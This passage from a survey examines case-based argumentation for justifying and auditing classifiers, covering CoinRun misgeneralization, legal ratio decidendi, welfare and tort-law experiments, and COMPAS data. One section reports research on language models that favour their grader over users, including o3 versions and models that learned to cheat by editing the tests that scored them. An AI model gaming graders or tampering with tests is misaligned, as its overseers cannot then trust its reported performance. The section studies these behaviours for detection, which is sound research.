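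Permitting fewer compensations would make winning harder. Van Woerkom and colleagues consider several formal requirements, for example that adding favourable features should never undo a compensation. They also note a defect in the original definition of justification, which depends only on the focus case's values. Suppose two people were judged high risk, and the person in the focus case is 50 while the person in the precedent was 45. Someone may consider five years too small a difference to matter. But under that definition, any rule that lets other features compensate for an age of 50 also applies when the person in the precedent was 20. They fix this by defining justification as a relation between whole cases, so that it can take the precedent's values into account.

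### Taking preferences from the model itself

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025), in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, require an argument for each compensation, which can be used only if that argument survives counterarguments. They imagine a classifier that labels violent incidents as terrorism or not, where more casualties count towards terrorism and a more sophisticated weapon counts against it. A precedent labelled as terrorism had five casualties and a simple weapon, while the focus case has ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon. An expert might argue that casualties outweigh the weapon if there are at least four of them. Somebody else could raise an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and the expert could answer that the exception no longer applies once there are 30 casualties.

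Experts have seldom written such preferences down, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from the classifier whose output they want to justify. They use SHAP, a method that scores a feature's importance by averaging its contribution to the model's output over different combinations of features. Let W be the features on which the focus case is weaker than the precedent, B a set of features on which it is stronger, and Φ the total importance of a set. B may compensate for W if

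(Φ(B) − Φ(W)) / Φ(W) > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. A separate program learns simple classification rules from the data, and the conditions of these rules determine where each preference applies, for instance only to bombings in certain years. A simpler version without conditions appears in the most recent paper on the method, by Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. They set δ to 2, so B must be more than three times as important as W.

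Peters and colleagues take the scores from the classifier because scores from the rule-learning program would widen the gap between the classifier and its justification. This partly answers the worry about rationalization. If the proponent can win only because the model gives a postcode three times the weight of an income, the user has learned something about the model. But if the model overrates a feature, preferences based on its scores can also be used to justify its mistakes. A user who mistakes those preferences for expert knowledge will then see a well-supported argument for a bad decision. The scores are also averages over many cases, so they do not show that a feature was decisive in a particular case.

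There can be too many preferences to check them all. Peters and colleagues tried their method on a database of terrorist incidents, with a classifier that predicted whether an attack was a suicide attack. They obtained 56 stable rules, and up to 115,192 distinct preferences were possible. They think experts could realistically inspect the rules and the strongest preferences, but not every preference.

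Adding up importance scores also assumes that the features are not strongly correlated, which Peters and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. They therefore block a preference if the features in B are too strongly correlated with one another. In misgeneralization, though, the troublesome correlation is usually between the intended feature and its stand-in, and this check does not apply if one is in W and the other in B.

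The 2025 method keeps the empty compensation as a last resort, although Peters and colleagues call it "somewhat unsatisfactory". They remove it in the more recent paper, where AF-CBA has to choose the outcome itself. The proponent can then fail for both outcomes, which they regard as informative because it indicates that precedent supports neither. An auditor of somebody else's model could remove the empty compensation for the same reason, and a win would then be more informative because the proponent could have lost.

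### The coin as a factor

CoinRun, in which an agent trained to fetch a coin learned to run right, is simple enough to work through completely. Reduce the game to the question of whether the agent should go to a given place, and describe each place by two factors. C means that the coin is there, and R means that the place is the right-hand end of the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the case base contains only two kinds of case:

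- {C, R}: go
- { }: do not go

Both factors favour going. The designers would agree about C but not about R, though nothing in the training data indicates their disagreement. In their experiments, Prakken and Ratsma set the direction of each feature by its correlation with the outcome, and here C and R both correlate perfectly with going.

Now move the coin. There are two new kinds of place, {R}, the right-hand end without a coin, and {C}, a coin somewhere else. The first precedent does not force the agent to go to either, because each lacks a factor that the precedent had. The second precedent does not force the agent to stay away, because each has a factor in favour of going that the precedent lacked. Both are hard cases. The table shows what the proponent has to assume to defend each possible output. (Here C and R count as dimensions with the values 0 and 1, because a case without any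 factors is not citable in the factor version of the game.)

| Place | Output | Precedent cited | Necessary assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R} | go | {C, R}: go | The missing coin does not matter |
| {R} | do not go | { }: do not go | Being at the right-hand end does not matter |
| {C} | go | {C, R}: go | Not being at the right-hand end does not matter |
| {C} | do not go | { }: do not go | The presence of the coin does not matter |

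An agent that has learned to run right goes to {R}. The proponent cites {C, R}, and the opponent objects that the coin is missing. {R} is no better for going than the precedent in any respect, so nothing can compensate for the missing coin, and the proponent must play the empty move. Anyone who knows that the game is about coins can see that the resulting assumption is wrong. In the variant by van Woerkom and colleagues, features on which the two cases are equal may also compensate. The proponent could then argue that being at the right-hand end makes up for the missing coin, which would show the fault even more plainly.

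Nothing in the theory makes this assumption worse than the others. The proponent also needs an empty move to defend an agent that correctly goes to a coin in the middle of a level, because the proponent has to assume that not being at the right-hand end does not matter. The two arguments have exactly the same form, and the user can tell them apart only by knowing the task. If we removed the empty move, the proponent could not defend any of the four outputs, and the sound agent would receive as many warnings as the faulty one.

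One output is also not enough to identify the rule. Four rules fit the training cases: go if there is a coin, go if the place is the right-hand end, go only if both are true, and go if either is true. An agent that goes to {R} may be following the second or the fourth. Only its response to {C} separates these, since it would go there under the fourth rule but not the second. In this small example, the outputs for {R} and {C} are together enough to identify the rule. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible combinations, so a realistic list of factors would leave far more to test.

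Suppose next that nobody thought to list R. The first precedent becomes {C}: go, and the right-hand end without a coin is described as { }, like any other empty place. Precedent forces the agent not to go there. When it goes anyway, it breaks precedent, which is a stronger warning than an unforced output. With C as the only feature, the proponent has no precedent to cite for going, so the game cannot start. If the list contained another feature shared by the coin's location and the empty right-hand end, the proponent could cite the coin case and dismiss the missing coin, but only by contradicting the second precedent. The auditor cannot name a reason for the violation, because nothing on the list distinguishes this empty place from those the agent ignores. An agent that sometimes wandered off at random would break precedent in the same way.

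Leaving out C would be worse. The first precedent would then be {R}: go, which forces the agent to go to the right-hand end whether or not there is a coin, so the audit would give no warning. Nobody auditing CoinRun would forget the coin, but in other data the intended feature may be the hard one to record. For example, a hospital's table may well include where each X-ray was taken but omit the subtle signs of pneumonia.

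Whichever list the auditor uses, the fault appears only where C or R is present without the other. On levels like those in training, the agent meets only {C, R} and { }, and precedent forces the correct output for both, so cases that separate C from R have to come from outside those levels.

The theory still lets an auditor work out, from the list of factors and the training cases, which combinations no precedent settles. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct rule or run the agent. Here those combinations are {C} and {R}, so those are the levels the auditor should build. This works only if R is on the list of factors.

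### The missing ratio decidendi

Lawyers would recognise the difficulty with {C, R}: go. They have long disagreed about how to find the ratio decidendi of a case, which is the ground of the decision and the part that binds later courts. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, gives four reasons for not treating the judge's stated rule as the ratio. The judgment may state no rule, the stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, and the judges in an appeal court may state unrelated rules.

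In 1930, Arthur Goodhart proposed a different test, which finds the ratio by identifying the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. Priestley (2018) observes in *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* that choosing different facts as material may change what the case decided. This is the choice between C and R. The training case supports going to coins wherever they are if the coin is the material fact, and running right if the position is material.

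Goodhart's test relies on the judge's reasoning, which a label such as "go" lacks. A designer could supply a reason by recording C as the ground of the decision, as in Horty's reason model. The precedent would then force the agent to go to {C}, since the recorded reason is present and nothing counts against it. But {R} would remain a hard case, because a court that relied on one fact has not held that another fact could never be enough. To settle {R}, the designer would have to decide that case too, or declare that position is not a reason for going anywhere.

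Another critic, Julius Stone, argued in 1959 that there is no unique or necessary way to categorise the facts of a case. The snail in the ginger beer can be categorised as a snail, a contaminant or a hidden danger. The auditor in the coin example faces the same problem when listing the factors. Two auditors may watch the same agent in the same levels, but only the one who lists R can name what went wrong.

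Lücke defends a clarified version of Goodhart's theory that is close to what AF-CBA does. He argues that "facts" should mean the actual facts of the precedent, which later courts apply by analogy, and not classes of facts from which they deduce an answer. "Material" should mean important for justifying the decision. On this reading, a lawyer can argue from a precedent without first extracting a general rule, just as AF-CBA compares whole cases without stating one. But an auditor looking for misgeneralization wants to know the rule, or at least which features the model depends on. For that purpose, a fact is material if changing it would change the model's output, whether or not it helps justify that output.

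An auditor can give the model {R} and then {C} and observe what it does, whereas a lawyer cannot ask a long-dead judge how the case would have gone without the snail. The model's responses reveal its grounds but not those of the designers, who would still have to say what they meant by "go".

### Training labels or the model's own outputs

So far the precedents have been training labels, which record what the model was supposed to learn. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, propose building the case base from the model's own past outputs instead. They wanted a method that works even if a vendor keeps the training data secret or the data have disappeared by the time someone wants an explanation. At the Netherlands National Police, where one of them works, privacy rules sometimes kept staff from seeing the data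 behind a classifier they were allowed to use.

The change also affects what an audit can find. Suppose the right-running agent has encountered all four kinds of place. Its own outputs give this case base:

- {C, R}: go
- {R}: go
- {C}: do not go
- { }: do not go

These cases are consistent with each other. The second forces the first, and the third forces the fourth, so the landmarks are {R}: go and {C}: do not go. Together they show the rule the agent learned, which is that the right-hand end is enough and a coin is not. Studying the training labels could not have revealed this rule, because the labels are the same whichever of the four rules the agent learned. An auditor can judge the model against a case base of labels, but needs a case base of its outputs to sample the function it learned.

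However, outputs can hide a fault when they serve as precedents in the argument game. The next time the agent goes to an empty right-hand end, the proponent can cite its earlier mistake as a precedent and win without assuming anything. Peters and colleagues recognise that misclassifications carry over into the case base in this way. They consider it an advantage that the justifications come closer to the classifier, but they leave open whether it is better to justify a misclassification with correct labels or with the classifier's own, and they insist on telling users which kind they are seeing. An auditor can use both. If past outputs force a decision that the labels leave open, the model has gone beyond what its training data determine, and somebody should check whether the decision is correct.

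Conflicts between precedents also have different causes in the two case bases. Among labels, they can result from careless annotators, from decision-makers who disagreed, or from a feature that mattered to the decision but is missing from the table. Carelessness cannot explain conflicts among the outputs of a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. If the classifier goes to {R} but not to {C, R}, then either the coin counts against going, contrary to the assumed direction, or the classifier responds to something not on the list. A conflict among outputs is therefore direct evidence that the auditor's description does not fit the learned function.

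Peters and colleagues compared the two kinds of case base on records of 7,032 telephone customers, some of whom had switched to another provider. They trained a classifier on half of the customers and added its predictions for the other half to a case base one by one, repeating the procedure three times. The predictions conflicted with one another less than the true labels did. The classifier had therefore learned something more regular than its data, and a case base of labels would have made it look less regular than it was. Peters and colleagues suggest that the classifier had misclassified the exceptional customers who caused the conflicts.

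They also propose a way to avoid citing dubious precedents. The simplest version looks at all the cases at least as strong for a precedent's outcome as the precedent itself, and scores the precedent by the share of them that received that outcome. If there are four such cases, including the precedent, and three received its outcome, the score is 0.75. Between otherwise comparable precedents, the proponent prefers the one with the higher score. This makes justifications tidier, but an auditor should examine the conflicting cases before using the scores to choose precedents. When R is missing from the list, the agent's rare visits to an empty right-hand end look like odd exceptions among the thousands of empty places it ignored, but they are the only trace of the fault.

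If the agent has been used only on levels like those in training, {C} and {R} will be missing from the case base of past outputs as well as from the case base of labels. The gap is much easier to fill with outputs, because a new output requires only an input, and nobody has to decide what the right answer is, as they would for a new label. An auditor who has listed both factors and can construct the two missing places needs only two more runs of the agent to complete the case base.

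## Experiments in which the correct rule is known

To test whether a method can expose a wrong rationale, researchers need to know exactly which rule a system was meant to learn. They usually invent a rule or take one from a statute, generate cases from it and train the system on those cases. They can then construct new cases in which a wrong rule and the right one give different answers.

### A benefit with six conditions

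The 1993 welfare-benefit experiment, by Trevor Bench-Capon, was of this kind. The imaginary benefit helps pensioners pay for hospital visits. An applicant qualifies only if the applicant

1. has reached pension age (60 for women, 65 for men),
2. has paid at least four of the last five yearly contributions,
3. is the patient's spouse,
4. is not absent from the UK,
5. has no more than £3,000 in capital, and
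6. lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions involve 12 features, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, generating the data and training the networks 50 times for each set-up.

Both studies used two kinds of training set, each with half of the applicants eligible. In an ordinary set, every ineligible applicant is made to fail one of the six conditions, with equal numbers assigned to each condition. All their other features are random, so they fail 4.1 conditions on average. In a single-failure set, every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition.

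Steging and colleagues test age and distance separately, each time varying one condition while everyone satisfies the other five. The table gives the average accuracy of networks with one hidden layer.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
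| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

With 2,400 ordinary training cases, larger networks did no better, and all of them scored between 50% and 53% on the age and distance tests. Half of the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approved everybody would score 50%. In the age test, 57.5% are ineligible, so a network that refused everybody would score 57.5%, higher than any of these networks did.

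The cause is the training data, since four of the six conditions are enough to classify 98.95% of ordinary cases. The sampling rules in the replication show how little the data contain about age. Suppose an applicant fails on age by design and everything else is random. The chance of satisfying the other five conditions anyway is

3/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 × 1/2 ≈ 0.7%,

where the fractions are the chances of having paid enough contributions, being the spouse, not being absent, having little enough capital and living at the right distance. An ordinary set of 2,400 cases has 200 applicants who fail on age by design, so on average only one or two of them fail on age alone. A single-failure set of the same size has 200.

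This explains why the networks learned more about age and distance from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones. In the smaller experiment, though, accuracy on the ordinary test fell by almost three points, so anyone choosing between the two networks by that measure would have picked the one with the worse rationale. The repair was also incomplete in 1993, when even networks trained on single-failure cases started approving women at about 45 and men at about 50. In the replication, the thresholds were 60 and 65 after training on 50,000 single-failure cases.

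The networks could learn both the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's eligibility rule to these two conditions and removed the irrelevant features, networks with two or three hidden layers scored above 98% on both tests, even after training on ordinary cases. With only two conditions, many ineligible applicants fail just one, so a network must learn both to do well.

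Checking which features the networks used would not have reliably exposed the fault. Bench-Capon tried running a trained network backwards, from "eligible" to the inputs, to see which input values came out. This cannot work for distance, because living far away helps the spouse of an out-patient and hurts the spouse of an in-patient, and the two effects cancel out. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, tried SHAP, which scores each feature's importance. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP ranked distance no higher than the irrelevant features, which was a correct warning. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, it gave distance and patient type high scores, although that network got only 64% on the distance test. The scores could not show that the network was using the right features in the wrong way.

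### Imputability in Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tested a real legal rule. Two articles of the Dutch civil code require people to repair damage they caused if their act was unlawful and imputable to them. An act is imputable if the person was at fault, or if legislation or common opinion makes them answerable for it. There is an exception for someone who violated a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent this sort of damage. The team described each case by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. The law requires repair in 112 of them.

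The team trained networks on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the combinations. Networks with three hidden layers scored 98.23% on an ordinary test. To test imputability, they used the 128 combinations that meet every other requirement. In 16 of these, the act is not imputable, so the networks should have output 0, but their average output was 0.875.

Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks misjudged 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, but they base this figure on the average output, which is not an error rate. The networks classified 91.45% of the 128 combinations correctly and made no mistakes on the imputable ones, so they must have misjudged about 68% of the non-imputable ones. By either figure, they had largely ignored a central concept of the law.

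An ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Half of its cases require repair, and the other half are a random sample of the 912 combinations that do not. A network that ignored imputability but got everything else right would fail on only 16 of those 912, and so score about 99.1%.

*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, a later paper by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, tests whether the repair also works on poorer data. They generated cases about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, using a model that legal experts had built from 32 yes-or-no factors. The factors determine five issues, and there is a violation only if all five are true. The score was a correlation measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Networks trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.49 overall but 93.09 and 94.94 on tests of the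 two most complex issues. When at most one issue was false in each training case, those two scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and the overall score rose too. The advantage was greatest with small training sets. It persisted when they made some factors unknown, and when they flipped up to about 30% of the factors at random.

The authors concede that someone who knows the rule this well would do better to program it directly than to train a network. But a tester may need to know only part of the rule. Someone who knows only that the hospital benefit is for pensioners could take a few hundred approved applicants, change their ages to 30 and see whether the network still approves them.

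### Reading a rule from its landmarks

These experiments test networks with contrasting cases and involve no citing of precedents, so they provide no direct evidence about precedent arguments. We can still work out what such an argument would look like. Suppose the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases approves a 30-year-old who satisfies all the other conditions. The proponent in AF-CBA cites an approved 70-year-old, the opponent points out that the applicant is 40 years younger, and the proponent replies that this does not matter. A reader who knows what the benefit is for will see that the age difference does matter.

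Precedent could give a stronger warning. If the training data include a 58-year-old who was refused only because of age, the result model requires the refusal of any younger applicant who is no stronger in other respects. One such case is enough, though it would have little effect on a network's training. The auditor would have to leave out the 52 irrelevant features, since otherwise hardly any two applicants would be comparable on every feature. Someone would also have to think of submitting the 30-year-old, because most 30-year-olds in ordinary data fail several other conditions too, and the network's refusals of them look sound.

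Landmarks, the cases whose outcome no other case forces, might reveal a rule more directly. To test this, van Woerkom and three co-authors (2024) took records of people whom the COMPAS risk tool had assessed, and kept only age and the number of earlier offences. They replaced the record of who actually reoffended, which fits the result model badly, with the output of a known rule. A program called CORELS had derived the rule from the original data, and the team left out a clause about sex. A person is high risk if

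- aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Everyone else is low risk. After the team removed duplicates, 907 cases remained. None of them conflicted, and only six were landmarks.

| Age | Earlier offences | Label | Whom the landmark settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | low risk | anyone 21 or older with at most 1 offence |
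| 24 | 3 | low risk | anyone 24 or older with at most 3 |
| 20 | 0 | high risk | anyone 20 or younger |
| 23 | 2 | high risk | anyone 23 or younger with at least 2 |
| 68 | 4 | high risk | anyone 68 or younger with at least 4 |
| 75 | 5 | high risk | anyone 75 or younger with at least 5 |

The two low-risk landmarks recover the low-risk half of the rule exactly. Under the rule, a person is low risk if they are at least 21 and have at most three earlier offences, unless they are 21 to 23 and have two or three. The low-risk people are therefore those aged 21 or over with at most one earlier offence and those aged 24 or over with at most three, which are the groups that the landmarks settle.

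The high-risk landmarks recover less of the rule. Those at ages 20 and 23 cover the clauses about young people, but under the last clause four offences should be enough for a high-risk label at any age. In the data, nobody over 68 had exactly four offences, and nobody over 75 had more than three. Precedent therefore does not decide the case of a 70-year-old with four offences or an 80-year-old with ten. A system that had wrongly learned to treat everyone over 75 as low risk would give the same 907 labels, so the landmarks cannot rule out the kind of error an auditor is looking for.

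The team counted all ages from 100 upwards as a single value and added one more case, a person of that age with four offences. They labelled it high risk, which they could do because they knew the rule. This case makes the landmarks at 68 and 75 redundant, and the remaining five are enough to recover the whole rule.

This example is unusually favourable because it has two features, each of which always favours the same outcome. In the tort-law data, not every feature does. Those data contain all 1,024 combinations of features, so there are no gaps, and they have 18 landmarks, but only 98.6% of the cases are free of conflict.

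The conflicts come from the feature recording whether someone violated a statutory duty. Such a violation can make an act unlawful, which favours repair, but it can also trigger the exception, which counts against it. Of the 112 combinations that require repair, 42 include a violation and 70 do not, so a statistical method for choosing directions will treat a violation as counting against repair. If someone must pay only because of such a violation, the a fortiori principle then implies that a person who did the same thing without violating any duty has an even stronger obligation to pay, although that person did nothing unlawful. Fourteen cases conflict in this way, and they account for the missing 1.4%. The model correctly handles the exception for a ground of justification, such as self-defence, because it can only count against repair.

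The welfare data fit much worse because of the distance condition. Van Woerkom and co-authors compared two statistical methods for choosing directions, which disagreed only about distance. 71.1% of the cases were free of conflict under one method and 48.5% under the other. In the version with only the age and distance conditions, a single refusal forced the refusal of every eligible applicant. This can easily happen if the chosen directions favour old age, women, in-patients and long distances, because the strongest possible applicant is then a very old woman who lives 100 miles from her husband's hospital bed. She is ineligible, so by the a fortiori principle everyone else is too.

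The conflicts disappeared when the team removed sex, patient type and distance and relabelled the data with one pension age for everybody. A program then searched for an applicant whose case no precedent settled, labelled it by the known rule, added it to the precedents and searched again. It ended with 19 landmarks that settle every possible application correctly. The same search could use a model's outputs as labels to generate contrasting cases for an audit, provided that an increase in a given feature always favours the same outcome.

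All these landmark analyses use data labelled by a rule and involve no trained network. They establish when a set of precedents can express a rule. Reading a network's rule from its outputs requires that the precedents can express it, but the analyses do not show that anyone can recover the rule this way in practice.

### When the grader and the users want different things

A test of goals may have to vary what the system believes, and a tester cannot set a belief directly, like a value in a table. Højmark and colleagues used their invented documents to vary a language model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards might not have worked, since a capable model could disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

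At first the researchers varied the wishes of only one party at a time, which gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, also adopted a coding style when the documents attributed the preference to EU law, because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that acts only on users' wishes might follow the grader's preference on the assumption that users share it.

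The final method therefore makes the parties disagree. Let f be a harmless habit, such as putting text in double quotation marks when writing code, and let ¬f be the alternative. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants f and another party D, such as the users, wants ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy shows the habit, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − logit R(G wants ¬f, D wants f),

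where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Logits keep differences comparable when a habit is very rare or very common. The measure also works for less harmless behaviour. For the broken honesty promises, the rates already given correspond to a Δ of about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and about 0.7 for the earlier one.

To test the method on models with known goals, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over the users for the model trained to please users. The team argues that this model had learned its goal poorly and that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is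 plausible, and the training did shift the measure towards users, but the method still failed to identify the intended party on those tasks.

A second check used two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored them. For one coding habit, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing tests.

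The team then applied the method to four successive versions of o3. The model's preference for the grader over every other party, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents instead set users, leadership and EU law against one another. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that later versions were more easily swayed by any document.

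As in the welfare experiments, the evidence comes from a contrast, here between two copies of a model that differ in one belief. No one cites a training case, and as in CoinRun, the training cases would support either goal equally well. A negative result is hard to interpret when nobody knows the model's goal in advance. If a new model shows no preference for the grader, it may not have one, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results.

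## Tests on ordinary datasets and on the COMPAS risk tool

Most real datasets have no known correct rule to compare a system against. An auditor can still count how often precedent settles a case and how often the cases contradict one another. Researchers have made these counts for ordinary datasets and records from COMPAS, a tool that estimates people's risk of reoffending.

### Mushrooms, telephone customers and applicants

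Prakken and Ratsma tried their argument game on three public datasets, which describe mushrooms that are edible or possibly poisonous, telephone customers who stayed or left, and applicants whom a master's programme admitted or refused. Van Woerkom points out that all three seem at least partly artificial. The telephone company is fictional, the mushrooms are hypothetical samples, and the creator of the admissions data entered values by hand "with no specific pattern".

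Each case served in turn as the focus case, with all the others as possible precedents. A win is trivial if some precedent already forces the outcome the proponent defends, even if another precedent forces the opposite outcome.

| | Mushrooms | Customers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Equally good precedents per case (average) | 82 | 77 | 106 |
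| Trivial wins for the recorded outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Trivial wins for the opposite outcome | 1.2% | 51.6% | 20.2% |

An auditor who reads one justification therefore sees one of about 77 to 106 that the method ranks equally. This is mostly harmless when precedent forces the outcome, because every tied precedent then forces it without requiring an assumption. The choice of precedent matters in the other cases, because each one may require the user to accept a different assumption. Those cases averaged 9 ties for mushrooms, 19 for customers and 6 for applicants.

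The trivial wins are a bigger problem for an audit. In more than nine cases out of ten, the user sees a past case with the same outcome and no relevant differences, so there is no assumption to question. In random samples of 500 mushrooms and 500 customers, the share was only 77% and 62%. Larger datasets are more likely to contain a precedent that forces the outcome, so the game exposes fewer assumptions as the training data grows.

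A trivial win means less if the other side could also have won trivially. In the mushroom data, the other side almost never could, so a forced outcome is good evidence that the label is correct. In the customer data, the proponent could have won trivially with the wrong outcome in more than half of the cases.

Prakken and Ratsma also checked how often the proponent had to declare that differences don't matter without naming anything to offset them. Across three sets of 500 cases, they found only one case in which every best precedent required this. They consider such low numbers encouraging, but the result is less encouraging for an audit, because an empty move of this kind exposed the agent's fault in the CoinRun example, where nothing could make up for the missing coin. With 7 to 22 features, the focus case is nearly always better than the precedent in some respect, and the proponent can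 cite that as compensation even if it is irrelevant.

### Can the game pick out wrong predictions?

Those tests used recorded outcomes. To see how the method handles a model's mistakes, Prakken and Ratsma ran the game on the predictions of the most accurate of six classifiers for each of two datasets, the customers and the applicants. (Several classifiers made no mistakes on the mushrooms.) For applicants, the proponent won trivially for 95% of the correct predictions and 69% of the incorrect ones. For the full set of customers, the figures were 97% and 94%.

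The admissions percentages correspond to 32 wrong predictions out of 500. An auditor who reviewed only the predictions that no precedent forces would check 33 and find 10 of the mistakes. That is a much higher rate than checking applicants at random would give, but the auditor would miss the other 22 mistakes. With the customers, the same procedure would catch 6 or 7 of every 100 wrong predictions and flag 3 of every 100 correct ones. Prakken and Ratsma attribute the poor result to the size of the customer data and the many contradictions in them. In a sample of 500 customers, the gap was wider, at 76% against 59%.

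Even a method that caught all these mistakes might not detect misgeneralization, because a model that learned the wrong rule can still make correct predictions in cases like those in training.

Contradictions between cases may be a more useful warning. The customer classifier's weighted F1 score was 0.891 on customers whose records conflicted with nobody else's and 0.722 on the rest. (This score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest telling users when the precedents conflict over a focus case. The warning applies whatever caused the conflict, because the model is more often wrong on such cases.

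### Counting contradictions

One common measure of how far a dataset contradicts itself is the share of cases that conflict with no other case. By this measure, the mushrooms are 99% consistent, the applicants 80% and the customers 48%. Another common measure is the smallest number of cases that must be deleted to remove every conflict. For the customers, that is 798, or 11%. A few exceptional people can conflict with thousands of others, so a dataset can score badly on the first measure even when deleting relatively few cases would remove every conflict.

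Both measures depend on the direction assigned to each feature, meaning which outcome a higher value is assumed to favor. Prakken and Ratsma took the directions from each feature's separate correlation with the outcome. Van Woerkom and three co-authors compared this with logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together. With regression, consistency in their version of the customer data rose from 59% to 96%, which they take as a sign that regression is the better method.

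The improvement in consistency may be less impressive than it looks, because cases that don't bear on one another can't conflict. Under the regression directions, 6,009 of the 7,010 customers were landmarks, meaning that no other case forced their outcome, compared with 1,259 under the correlation directions. Precedent thus supported the recorded outcome of only about 14% of customers, down from 82%. The mushroom dataset is a better example of real consistency. Under the regression directions it had no conflicts, and 23 landmarks settled the other 8,101 cases. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of landmarks along with any consistency figure.

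Correlation works poorly for rare categories, because a category with few members can correlate only weakly with anything. In the COMPAS records, 0.4% of people are listed as Asian and 34% as white. The recorded reoffending rate was 28% for the Asian group, the lowest of any group, and 40% for the white group. Ordering the groups by correlation nevertheless ranked the white group as the least likely to reoffend and put the Asian group near the middle. An auditor who used that ordering would be testing the model against a false premise.

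Peters and colleagues (2023) measured the share of cases that would have to be deleted from each of six datasets. It was zero for online payments labelled as fraudulent or honest, 3% for the applicants, 8% for the customers, 15% for missed medical appointments, 17% for US Supreme Court decisions and 21% for reoffending in the COMPAS records.

To keep all these cases without relying on the exceptions, they score each precedent's authority. The simple score r, the share of agreeing cases among those at least as strong for the precedent's outcome, treats a precedent with one supporter like one with a thousand. The version they prefer therefore also uses a, the number of agreeing cases divided by the size of the whole case base:

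authority = 2ra / (r + a).

*Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness*, an earlier paper by Peters, Bex and Prakken, gives an example with seven customers. One precedent has three agreeing cases, including itself, and none against, so r = 1 and a = 3/7. Another has five agreeing cases and one against, so r = 5/6 and a = 5/7. The second has more authority, at 0.77 against 0.60, despite its lower r.

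For each focus case, Peters and colleagues counted the best precedents that forced the opposite outcome. With the preferred score, the total fell from 492,176 to zero for the COMPAS records and from 19,484 to 4 for the customers. It is unclear how the score produces this drop, because under the published definition a precedent with no relevant differences from the focus case always counts as a best precedent, however little authority it has.

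In the same study, replacing the labels with a classifier's past predictions hardly changed the number of trivial wins. With labels, the proponent won trivially for an average of 2,435 of 3,516 customers, so most justifications give the user no assumption to question with either kind of precedent. Peters and colleagues did not test the justifications on users, which they say a proper evaluation would require.

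### Why reoffending sets no precedent

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998, and US authorities use it to assess defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and alleged that the tool discriminated by race. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) reports a consensus that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but researchers continue to use the data.

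The COMPAS records contain both the tool's scores and whether each person was later jailed for a new offence. Van Woerkom first studied reoffending, using six features: age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and earlier offences. Of 5,873 distinct cases, 5,400 (92%) conflicted with at least one other.

The cases of two people together conflict with 4,061 of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. One was a 23-year-old man on a felony charge, with 11 earlier offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. By the a fortiori principle, nobody whose features pointed less strongly to reoffending should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. The other was a 49-year-old woman on a minor charge, with no earlier offences and no days in jail, who did reoffend. By the same principle, everyone whose features pointed more strongly to reoffending should have reoffended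 too, but 2,296 of them did not.

The 8% is compatible with the finding by Peters and colleagues that deleting 21% of their COMPAS sample would remove every conflict. Both can be true because most people conflict with somebody, but every conflict involves at least one person from an unusual minority.

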